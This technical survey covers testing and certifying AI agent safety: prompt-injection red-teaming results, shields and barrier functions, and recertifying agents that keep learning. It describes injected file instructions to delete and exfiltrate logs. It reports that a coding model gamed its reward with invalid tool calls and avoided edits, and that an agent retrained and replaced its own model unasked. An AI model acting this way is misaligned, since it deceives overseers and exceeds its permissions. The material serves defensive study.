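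The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw a similar jump with a single model. In its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest attack developed for that model succeeded in 81%. The testers developed the new attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the 81% isn't a result of tuning the attacks to the test tasks.

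Repeated attempts also raised the average attack success rate on five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would be close to 100%. The observed 80% suggests that the agent resisted some tasks consistently and others hardly at all, so a tester should report each task separately and measure success over repeated attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

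*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They broke all 13, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. These rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in real use, partly because participants could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack, which real attackers usually can't.

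The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that attacks on AI models were succeeding less often, though skilled attackers still got through about half the time when they had ten attempts. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. This result shows progress against the attacks in the benchmark, but a later attacker can adapt to Mythos 5 specifically.

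A large number of successful attacks can also give a false sense of coverage. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that a search that omits a whole class of attack can overstate a model's resistance, however well it adapts within the classes it includes. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that thousands of successes may be one attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

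### A protocol for adversarial tests

The tester should first write down what the adversary may do. In cooperative tasks, these limits decide the result. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a game in which two players collect coins for a shared reward. An unrestricted adversary collected none and every victim scored zero, so the scores gave no information about the victims. The paper limits the search to adversaries that play sensibly from their own point of view. In a warehouse, the rules might let the adversary move one pallet per episode but never seal off the building.

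The tester may have access to the model's weights, its output probabilities or only its final outputs, and should have at least as much access as a real attacker could get. Allowing more is safer, since the Go attacks transferred to programs that the adversary had never trained on.

The budget should cover computing power, the number of attempts, the number of separate training runs and the hours of human effort. For game players, the natural comparison is with the computing power used to train the victim. The passing attack on KataGo took 0.13% of that amount, the gift attack 6%, the first cyclic attack 14%, and the adversary that beat the nine-round defence in 42% of games took 26%. A tester who stopped at 1% might have found only the passing attack. For language-model agents, the budget should also include skilled people, because Nasr and colleagues note that they still find attacks that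 automated methods miss.

When the search ends, the tester freezes the strongest adversary and measures its success rate in new episodes. The episodes used to select it would exaggerate its success, just as they do when a team picks the best of 20 candidate policies. The failures in the new episodes give a lower limit on the worst-case failure rate. KataGo lost 36 of 50 games at 10 million visits, so its worst-case loss rate is at least about 60%, with 95% confidence.

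After every fix, the search starts again with at least the same budget. The old adversaries, along with attacks from elsewhere, are still useful for quickly checking that earlier repairs hold. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that had beaten the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. For the new search, it makes sense both to continue training the best old adversary and to restart training from a much earlier stage. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by restarting from an earlier stage. The fix also creates a new policy, so the ordinary certificate needs new runs too.

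If the search finds nothing serious, the report should describe the search and limit its claim to the adversary that the tester measured. For a repaired warehouse robot, it might read:

*The adversary could move one pallet per episode and could query the policy without limit. We trained five adversaries for 100 million steps each. The strongest caused 3 crashes in 1,000 new episodes, so the crash rate against this adversary is at most 0.77%, with 95% confidence. The same search found the known weakness of the previous release in four of five runs. We have no upper limit for other adversaries.*

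The sentence about the previous release reports a check on the search itself. If the search had missed a known weakness, its failure to find a new one would be very weak evidence that none exists.

An operator can certify an upper limit on the crash rate for every permitted adversary if there are few enough options to test them all. Suppose the adversary can put one pallet in any of 20 places and must choose before the robot's starting position is drawn. If the robot completes 299 episodes without a crash for each place, the operator can certify a 1% limit for all 20 after 5,980 episodes. No Bonferroni correction is necessary, because all 20 places must pass, and any place with a crash rate above 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing. But if the adversary can move the pallet at each of 100 steps, there are 20^100 possible sequences, too many to test, so the operator has to restrict the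 adversary further or use a filter that keeps the robot's actions safe whatever the adversary does.

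## Certifying a filter around the agent

A *shield* sits between the agent and its environment and blocks any action outside a permitted set. Suppose the warehouse operator installs one that keeps the robot out of the narrow corridor. Both policies now crash in 0.01% of episodes, down from 0.02% for policy A and 6% for policy B. If an adversary parks a pallet across the wide corridor, the robot stops and waits, so it avoids a crash but doesn't finish the job.

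A certificate from the agent's own runs depends on both the policy and the environment. A shield's certificate assumes that the agent always takes the most dangerous permitted action, so it holds for every policy behind the shield, including those not yet trained. It depends only on the environment and the permitted set, so the shield has to restrict every behavior that affects safety. If a future policy drives through the wide corridor at twice the speed, the 0.01% figure no longer applies unless the shield also limits speed.

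### Barrier functions and reachability

Robotics engineers often build shields from a *barrier function* h, which is zero or above in the states the robot should stay in and negative elsewhere. An action passes if it keeps h from falling too fast:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. If h is the distance to a wall and α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second from two metres away, but only at 0.1 metres per second from ten centimetres, so it never hits the wall. When the agent proposes a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the closest permitted one, by a formula that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out. Any controller that always chooses from the permitted actions keeps h from going negative (*Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2021) gives the standard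 statement).

To calculate the rate of change, the filter needs an equation for how the state responds to each action, and the guarantee depends on that equation being accurate. *ShieldNN* (2020) put a provably safe filter around three driving agents in a simulator. One of them still hit 0.5% of the obstacles, probably because the filter's model of the car was simpler than the simulated car. Luo and Ma, in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, allow for an uncertain model by requiring h to stay at or above zero in every next state that the model considers possible. But they say that how to get a model whose range of predictions reliably contains the true next state is an open problem, and in practice they estimate that range from the spread among several neural networks.

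*Reachability analysis* works backwards from the failure states to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. The filter then intervenes only when an action would lead into one of these states. This also needs a model of the environment, and Oh, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions. For a simulated car with more than 40 dimensions, they trained a neural network to estimate which states were safe. A filter that relied on this estimate reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. Another filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car came safely to a stop. This second filter had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks.

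### Reducing a transcript to a few facts

The operator of a language-model agent that edits files and sends emails usually has logs, but nobody has an equation of motion for such an agent. Baheri and Wei use the logs to build a shield with a PAC guarantee.

An engineer first picks a few true-or-false conditions that matter for safety. In the file-system example, these are whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has issued a destructive call. The state is the list of these values instead of the whole transcript, so the same states recur and the operator can count what happens in each. The actions are types of tool call. One of them, HALT, hands the task to a human and ends the episode.

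The certificate rests on four assumptions:

1. Given the current facts and the call, the rest of the transcript adds no information about which facts will hold next.
2. Harm is permanent, so an episode that has entered an unsafe state stays unsafe.
3. The agent can always halt, and halting is safe.
4. The outcome of a call doesn't depend on which agent made it.

The engineer also has to list the possible outcomes of each call, though not their probabilities.

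### Computing the worst permitted sequence

Suppose for a moment that the probabilities p(s′|s,a) are known. Let V_k(s) be the highest chance of harm that any agent behind the shield can cause from state s with k calls left. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after a halt. With no calls left, it is 0 in every other state as well. Otherwise,

V_k(s) = max over permitted a of Σ p(s′|s,a) × V_{k−1}(s′).

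For example, suppose a permitted call has a 2% chance of exposing a password, and once the password is exposed, another permitted call does irreversible harm. With two calls left, the worst agent causes harm with probability 2%. With ten left, it can try the first call up to nine times, so the probability rises to 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. An agent that makes the risky call once per task would have a risk of at most 2%, but a bound that covers every agent can't be lower than the worst agent's 17%.

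In practice, the probabilities are estimated from the logs of an agent that reacts to what it sees. If the agent stops using a tool after the first bad result, the number of records depends on the results, and the usual error formulas no longer hold. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number n₀ for each state–action pair before looking at the data and use exactly the first n₀ outcomes. If a pair has fewer, they assume nothing about it beyond the list of possible outcomes.

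For the other pairs, the true probabilities lie within a distance β of the observed frequencies, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences and

β = √((2/n₀) × ln((2^m − 2) × R/δ)).

Here m is the number of possible outcomes and R is the number of pairs with more than one possible outcome. With 50 pairs, two outcomes each, 1,000 visits per pair and δ = 5%, β is 0.123. Any probability that one outcome gains is lost by the other, so up to half of β, about 6 percentage points, can shift to the worse outcome at each step. With 100,000 visits per pair, the shift is at most about 0.6 points.

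The certificate comes from the same recursion with a second worst case inside it:

U_k(s) = max over permitted a, and over all probabilities q within β of the observed ones, of Σ q(s′) × U_{k−1}(s′).

The inner maximum is easy to find by moving as much probability as β allows from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous. Under the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, every agent whose executed calls are all permitted causes harm within T calls with probability at most U_T(s₀). The agent may act randomly, use the whole transcript or be under an attacker's control.

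The margins add up over an episode. If none of 1,000 recorded calls exposed the password, the recursion still has to allow a 6.2% chance per call, which makes the ten-call bound 44%. With 100,000 such calls, the ten-call bound is 5.4%. Much of this looseness comes from the formula. The zero-failure rule, with δ divided among the 50 pairs, would give a limit of 0.7% per call from the same 1,000 calls, nearly as tight as β with 100,000. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses exact binomial intervals in a closely related shield, but collects the samples by querying a simulator for every pair.

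If the risk bound U_T(s₀) is above the tolerated ε, the method removes permissions one at a time, preferring those whose removal reduces the risk most and that ordinary work uses least. It can always reach the target, because a shield that permits only HALT has zero risk. The operator may choose the shield using the same logs that certify it, because the confidence sets describe the environment, and if they contain the true values, the bound is correct for every possible shield at once. Reusing the logs this way would be a serious mistake when picking the best of 20 policies.

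### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells in which the nine central cells are unsafe and moves slip 16% of the time. From 12,000 logged episodes, the method produced a shield with a certified risk of 7.2%, eight times the true worst-case risk of 0.9%, which they could calculate exactly. The shield also forbade half of all state–action pairs. With 120,000 episodes, the certified risk for the same shield fell to 2.3%. They then repeated the procedure on 100 fresh data sets at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below the certified risk every time. By the zero-failure rule, the procedure's error rate at each size is at most 3%, with 95% confidence, which is within the 5% allowed.

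In the file-system example, the task is to make an authorised change in a production directory. An agent can do harm by giving itself write access before it has confirmation and then using that access, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that did neither.

A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact certified zero risk and forbade no actions. An adversary acting through it caused harm every time. A certificate for the scripted agent alone failed in the same way when the adversary took over. The robust shield also certified zero risk, but it forbade about four of the 96 state–action pairs, and the adversary never succeeded. The logs had no records of those pairs, so the recursion gave their worst listed outcome a probability of 100%. Forbidding every pair with fewer than 10 records was just as safe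 but ruled out 80% of all pairs.

A certificate of zero suggests that, once the four pairs are removed, no permitted call has a listed outcome that leads towards harm. If so, this experiment mainly tests the engineer's list, and the evidence for the confidence sets comes from the grid.

Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind the shield without refitting it. One was the scripted agent, and the others were Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes, each at two temperatures. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When the shield blocked a call, it requested another from the model, and it halted the episode after four blocked calls in a row. None of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm, which gives an upper limit on the harm rate of 2% for each controller and 0.29% for their average. The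 table shows five of the seven controllers.

| Controller | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Tasks completed without shield | Tasks completed with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
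| 7 billion, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of these controllers completed fewer tasks with the shield. The 3-billion-parameter model completed many more, because it tended to give itself write access too early. When the shield blocked this, the model went back to get the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model proposed the same forbidden call at the start of every episode until the shield halted it.

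The shield's lack of drawbacks on this task is weak evidence about harder ones, because an agent can finish this task without going near the forbidden calls. If the task were to delete old logs, either the shield would have to forbid part of the task or the operator would need records of safe deletions.

A filter can also lower performance by changing the states that the agent meets. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) found that a barrier filter often pushed a robot away from people and into positions that its policy had never encountered and could not recover from. A filter that only slowed the robot along its planned path kept task success at about 80%, the same as without a filter. Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that records from an agent without a filter may not be enough to determine the trade-off between safety and usefulness, because blocking one action changes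 what the agent proposes next. The 3-billion model's jump from 3.3% to 38.7% is an example. The harm bound therefore carries over to a new model, but the model's success rate has to be measured in new runs.

### What the certificate still assumes

The certificate depends on which facts are chosen. Baheri and Wei checked their choice by testing whether the outcome of a call still depended on the state before last, and found no sign of this in the 15 pairs with enough data. When they deliberately dropped the fact about confirmation, the test flagged four of seven pairs. The test can detect a poor choice of facts but can't prove that a choice is good. If two histories with the same facts can have outcome probabilities that differ by η in total, the bound over T calls rises by up to T × η/2. With ten calls, an η of 0.02 could add 10 percentage points.

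Software must also be able to determine the facts. In Ray's example of an email assistant, a program can check whether payments to one person exceed a daily cap. But detecting personal information in a message requires a fallible classifier, and an attacker may be able to reword the message so that the classifier misses the information. The shield then works with the wrong state, and a bound that assumes the facts are correct doesn't cover the error.

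The list of possible outcomes can't come from the logs alone because, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, no number of visits proves that an unseen outcome is impossible. One solution is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability, so that any outcome still unseen after enough visits can be ruled out. Otherwise the engineer has to work out which outcomes are possible. In the file-system test, the list included dangers that never appeared in the logs. An outcome missing from both, like the warehouse's new ramp, would make the certificate false without any warning. Adding outcomes that never happen loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

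The certificate covers prompt injection because it assumes that outcomes don't depend on the agent's identity. A malicious instruction in a file changes what the model proposes, and the bound already allows for any permitted proposal. An attacker can still defeat the certificate by changing what a permitted call does, for instance by replacing a harmless file with a link into the production directory. The certificate also doesn't cover a human counterpart or a rival program that behaves differently towards different agents. Opponents like the ones that beat KataGo adapt in this way, so to cover them the recursion would have to take the worst case over the opponent's moves too.

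Poor log coverage is less dangerous, because a pair with too few records makes the shield stricter and doesn't make the certificate false. The logs need many examples of normal work but don't need any of harm. However, halting must be safe in every state. It usually is when the agent works on a file system, but it isn't always for a car, as when Waymo's cars stood still during the San Francisco power cut.

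### Shields that switch to a backup controller

A robot's position and speed are hard to reduce to a few facts. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, keep the continuous state and rely on a simple backup controller instead. They assume that an engineer has already found a set of states in which this controller can keep the robot indefinitely. Before each action, a model learned from the robot's own data predicts a range of likely states for each step if the robot took the action and the backup controller then took over for N steps. If all the ranges are safe and the last lies inside the backup controller's set, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

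The chance of a violation in an episode is at most the sum of the per-step tolerances, so a tolerance of 0.01% per step over 1,000 steps gives a bound of 10%. In ten simulated tasks, the shielded agents had some violations early in training, before the model had enough data, but none at the end. The guarantee assumes that the model's ranges are accurate and that its errors roughly follow a bell curve. Baheri and Wei's confidence sets don't need that assumption about the errors, but they work only with a finite set of states.

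On a one-legged hopper, the backup controller took over at every step. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps, but the learned policy never controlled it. A shield like this is useful only if the backup controller can recover from a wide range of states.

Many learned filters come with no bound. *FAITH* (2026) proves a result for an ideal filter and states that it is not a guarantee for the trained one. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter with an exact simulator on eight combinations of robot policy and benchmark. The filter increased the share of safe episodes in all eight, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points, but did not bring them all to the same standard, and one went from 40% to 63%.

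### Unsafe habits behind the filter

Goodall and Belardinelli's learned policy was still unsafe without the shield at the end of training. This is a common objection to shields, because an agent that never experiences the consequences of a dangerous action is not trained to stop proposing it.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play two-player Snake. When tested without a shield, an agent trained without one won 870 of 1,000 games, while an agent trained with one won 698. Penalising the shielded agent for each blocked move raised its wins only to between 741 and 776. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found a much larger effect in teams of three simulated robots. When they removed the filter after training with a standard algorithm, 98.3% of episodes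 had a collision. The filter had turned many dangerous proposed actions into the same safe action, so the algorithm couldn't learn that they were dangerous. It had also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contained almost no examples of recovering from one.

The usual solution is to leave the filter on. With the shield active at test time, each of Könighofer and colleagues' agents won between 906 and 925 games, and none lost a game through a collision. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it. Oh and colleagues prove that this need not reduce performance in the long run. They show that if a perfect filter intervenes only when an action would make failure possible, the best policy with the filter performs as well as the best safe policy without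 it, though real filters usually intervene more often.

Gadipudi and colleagues instead train the policy to imitate the filter, using artificial states in which robots are about to collide. Without a filter, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Running without the filter avoids a central calculation that gets slower as the team grows, but loses the policy-independent guarantee. Their bound on the collision probability requires that the deployed robots don't visit any kind of state much more often than it appeared in the training examples, so the certificate again depends on the policy's own state distribution. When policies trained in teams of three were tested in teams of 16, 7% of episodes had a collision.

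Leaving the filter on doesn't help if the filter fails, for example through a software bug or a tool that bypasses it. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) notes that a filter keeps acting outside the conditions its design assumes, but without any guarantee. All seven of Baheri and Wei's controllers have the same certificate, yet without the shield they range from never causing harm to causing it in 84.7% of episodes. An operator can measure this difference by running each new model without the shield in a closed sandbox, and can log blocked calls during deployment to see how often the shield is preventing an accident.

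## Renewing certificates for an agent that keeps learning

An operator with a good shield can replace the model behind it without a new certificate. Most agents have no such shield, and some change several times a day, so users may already be using the next version by the time a tester has certified the current one.

### What changes after release

An agent can change after release through its weights, its stored memories, the tools it has written for itself, its prompts and its connections to other services. Changes to the last four are easy to miss because the weight file stays the same.

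But the weights only fix how the model turns its complete input into an action, so the policy can change while the weights stay the same. Suppose a language model steers the warehouse robot and has saved a note that the narrow corridor is two minutes quicker. The next day, the robot reaches the fork with the same weights and camera image, but the model reads the note and sends it down the narrow corridor. Editing the prompt can also change the policy. A tool that the agent writes for itself adds an action it didn't have during certification. A new connection, for example to a mailbox, also adds actions, and it lets strangers put text in front of the agent, so the environment changes too.

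*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-improving agent's policy broadly, as its model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps and prompts the agent uses to handle a task). Any of these may change after each task.

Deleting all notes before each episode keeps the episodes independent, but if the deployed agent keeps its notes, the result describes the agent only as it is when first deployed. The tester can instead load the same snapshot of the memory before every episode. If each customer's copy builds up its own memory, the tester can load the memory of a randomly chosen customer for each episode. The certificate then covers the average across customers, and one customer's copy could be far worse.

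### A coding model that retrains every five hours

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. In each round, which takes about five hours, the team collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

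*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a technical reason for the hurry in the case of an older Cursor model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The training method needs on-policy data, so after every update the team has to release the new version and collect fresh data from it. The release and data collection together took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Live training improved Composer on average. In a test with real users, its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model also found two ways to avoid bad scores. The team discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed the second habit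 through monitoring and changed the reward.

A count of harmful edits would have fallen as Composer stopped editing. A certificate for such an agent therefore has to count an unfinished task as a failure, as GS and colleagues do for robots.

A test of 2,995 one-minute episodes takes 50 hours on one machine, long enough for ten releases at Cursor's pace. Running the episodes in parallel solves that problem, but changes and statistical errors still accumulate over many releases.

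### Experiments on agents that lose their caution

Shao and colleagues tested how self-improvement affects agents' safety when no adversary is involved. In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of real software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that helped. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those notes. In another, a program rearranged an agent's workflow over 20 iterations to make it better at coding. Neither experiment changed any model weights.

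| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After adding a caution to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refuses harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attack succeeds | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refuses harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attack succeeds | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The seemingly harmless new workflow generated three answers and picked the best, but the selection step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one. In the memory experiment, some of the drop may come from the longer prompt rather than from anything the agent had learned. This makes no difference for a certificate, because the deployed agent would have the longer prompt too.

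*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how such a memory can go wrong when the agent stores episodes that earned good feedback and later retrieves the ones that resemble its current task. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent with this kind of memory for 100 rounds, testing it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. Ten queries are a very small test, since even a clean score supports only an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate, but the logs make this explanation plausible. Safety also declined in a 7-billion-parameter model that retrained its own weights for 200 steps, but gradually.

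To test self-written tools, the team gave agents pairs of similar tasks. For example, an agent might first unpack an ordinary archive, for which it could write a tool, and then unpack one that might contain a file path designed to overwrite something elsewhere on the computer. Across 25 such pairs and eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. The researchers chose each pair to expose a particular weakness, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary work. The agents were also poor at inspecting other people's tools. Given 371 samples of popular software with malicious code hidden inside, the best of six models refused 7.3%. Explicitly instructing it to check for danger raised that to 69%.

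An agent may change its own weights without being asked. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), the security company Irregular gave a coding agent a routine maintenance task, and the agent retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and future copies of itself.

### How small changes add up

An operator might try to control this by allowing only small updates. By the policy-ratio bound of Cloete and colleagues, a cap of 1.01 over 20 decisions lets one update raise the failure bound by a factor of

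1.01^20 ≈ 1.22.

If each update may differ from the one before it by the same cap, ten updates can raise it by a factor of

1.01^(20 × 10) ≈ 7.3.

A certified limit of 0.1% becomes 0.12% after one update and 0.73% after ten. After 35 updates, the formula gives a limit above 100%. At one update every five hours, 35 updates take about a week.

The real risk may grow much more slowly, since later updates can undo earlier ones. But it can grow steadily without anyone noticing. Suppose each update to policy A makes the robot 1% more likely to take the narrow corridor. The first update raises the share of such episodes from 0.05% to 0.0505%, which no practical test would detect. After 643 updates, or about four and a half months at the same pace, the robot takes the narrow corridor in 30% of episodes and has become policy B. Even the last update raises the crash rate only from about 5.95% to 6.01%,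 so a comparison with the previous version would still look fine.

The remedy is to measure every update against the last certified policy instead of the last released one. If the total ratio to the certified policy never exceeds 1.01, the factor stays at 1.22 after any number of updates. The operator has to keep the certified version running to compute its probabilities, and the agent soon reaches the limit on how far it can change. The operator then needs new runs to certify a new reference policy.

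### Dividing the error probability among renewals

The risk that at least one bound is false grows with the number of tests, as it did with the 20 candidate policies. With 100 independent tests at 95% confidence, that risk can reach 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests, but an operator who plans to renew indefinitely doesn't know that number. Shares that shrink fast enough solve the problem. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the operator can give the j-th renewal an error probability of

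δ_j = (6/π²) × δ/j².

The shares then add up to δ, however long the series continues. The policies may depend on the results of earlier tests, provided that each test uses new episodes run after the policy is frozen. A failed test also uses up its share, so a team that retrains and tries again uses the next one.

The table shows the cost for a limit of 0.1% and δ = 5%.

| Renewal | Error probability | Clean episodes needed | Chance that policy A passes |
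|---|---|---|---|
| Single certificate | 5% | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1st | 3.0% | 3,492 | 50% |
| 10th | 0.030% | 8,095 | 20% |
| 100th | 0.00030% | 12,698 | 8% |
| 1,000th | 0.0000030% | 17,301 | 3% |

The number of episodes grows slowly, but the last column shows that Policy A, which crashes at one fifth of the permitted rate, would still fail its hundredth renewal 92% of the time. A long series of renewals therefore needs larger tests that allow a few crashes.

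An operator who can set a maximum number of renewals needs fewer clean episodes overall. If 100 renewals share the allowed error probability equally, each needs about 7,600 clean episodes. Customers may not need all the certificates to be true together. One who relies only on this week's certificate may accept a 5% error probability for each test. Even then, fewer than 95% of the issued certificates may be true, because if every candidate is slightly too dangerous, every certificate issued is false.

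### Tests that allow constant checking

Between renewals, the operator will want to check the crash count after every episode. An ordinary confidence interval is unsuitable for this because, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains, it is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats monitoring as a betting game. Imagine that the operator starts with one euro and bets, episode after episode, that the crash rate is above the certified 0.1%. A crash multiplies the money by 10, and an episode without one multiplies it by 0.991 (that is, 0.99/0.999). If the crash rate is exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is

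0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 ≈ 1,

so the game is fair. If the crash rate is lower, the operator loses money on average. A result called Ville's inequality states that in such a game the chance of ever reaching 1/α times the starting sum is at most α. The operator can therefore look after every episode and raise an alarm at 20 euros, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

Two crashes trigger the alarm if there have been at most 177 clean episodes since the start. If policy B replaced policy A on the first day, its 6% crash rate would trigger the alarm after about 33 episodes on average, nearly always at the second crash. A 1% crash rate would take about 270 episodes.

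The multipliers 10 and 0.991 come from betting on a crash rate of 1%, so they suit a large increase. If the true rate is 0.2%, twice the limit, the money still tends to shrink over a long run of episodes, and this bet will probably miss the increase. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) makes the general point that the false-alarm guarantee holds without a preset schedule for checking the data, but the speed of detection depends on the bet. The operator can split the starting euro among several bets on increases of different sizes.

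After 10,000 clean episodes, the euro has shrunk to almost nothing, so a sudden change would take many crashes to show up. Change-detection methods deal with this by restarting the bet, as *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) does to monitor models that predict loan defaults. The simplest version tops the money back up to one euro whenever it falls below that. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually come. With the alarm at 10,000 euros, false alarms come at least 10,000 episodes apart on average. Policy B would trigger this alarm at about its fifth crash, after some 83 episodes.

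The policy doesn't have to stay fixed, which is the main advantage for an agent that keeps learning. The argument holds as long as each new episode has at most a 0.1% chance of failing, given everything that has happened so far. An alarm is therefore evidence that some version of the policy has exceeded that limit. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that the current version is within the limit, since that version may be only a few hours old.

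The operator also has to learn about failures promptly. Composer gets its feedback within about an hour, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect longer tasks, where users may return only every few hours. The operator could then learn of one version's failures when the next is already in use.

### SafeAdapt: keeping every update inside a certified region

All the methods so far count failures or limit how far the policy may move. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, instead look for a region of weights in which every policy is safe and restrict training to it.

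An engineer first supplies a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. A program uses the rule to list every *critical state*, a state with at least one unsafe action. In a grid world with holes in the ice, the critical states are the squares next to a hole.

Starting from a safe policy, the method gives every weight an interval around its current value and makes the intervals as wide as it can. It checks a set of intervals by passing them through the network to get a range for each output. In every critical state, the safe actions must have a total probability above M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state. If three of four actions are safe, that threshold is 75%. The most likely safe action then has a probability above 25%, and the unsafe action has one below 25%. An agent that always takes its most likely action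 therefore acts safely in these states.

After that, the agent can learn a new task by any method that improves the weights in small steps. Whenever a step takes a weight outside its interval, the method moves it back to the nearest end. The guarantee for the old task holds with certainty after every update and doesn't weaken as updates accumulate. It also doesn't depend on the state distribution, because it covers all critical states, even those the agent never visits.

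Anisimov and colleagues compared this with unrestricted training and with *elastic weight consolidation*, a standard method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. A large enough reward can outweigh that penalty. After the agents learned a second task, the researchers tested them on the first.

| Environment | Method | Critical states with a safe choice (old task) | Safe episodes (old task) | Success on new task |
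|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | Unrestricted | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | Unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 93% | 100% | 100% |
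| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Poisoned Apple rows show most clearly why the state distribution matters. All three methods produced only safe episodes, so a tester who counted failures would have passed them all. But two of them left the agent with an unsafe choice in 7% of the critical states, and the agent happened not to visit those states. The Frozen Lake comparison may be slightly unfair to elastic weight consolidation, because the researchers report only one penalty strength and a stronger one might have preserved more.

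The method needs a finite set of states, a correct label for every unsafe action and a complete list of critical states. The warehouse operator could list the fork as critical and mark the narrow corridor as unsafe, and no permitted update would then send the robot there. But an update may still introduce high speed in the wide corridor if nobody has marked it as unsafe. The certificate also covers only the old task, so the agent may learn to do something dangerous in the new one.

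For a language-model agent, the list would have to include every transcript in which some action is unsafe. A new memory changes the transcript but leaves the weights inside their intervals, so the guarantee wouldn't cover that change. The interval calculation also gets looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the region. For now, the method is suited to small networks with well-understood hazards.

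### SteinGate: comparing new runs with a safe reference

A learning agent's recent episodes can show that something is wrong even when nobody can list the dangerous states. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses these episodes to decide in each round whether the agent may continue learning to earn more reward.

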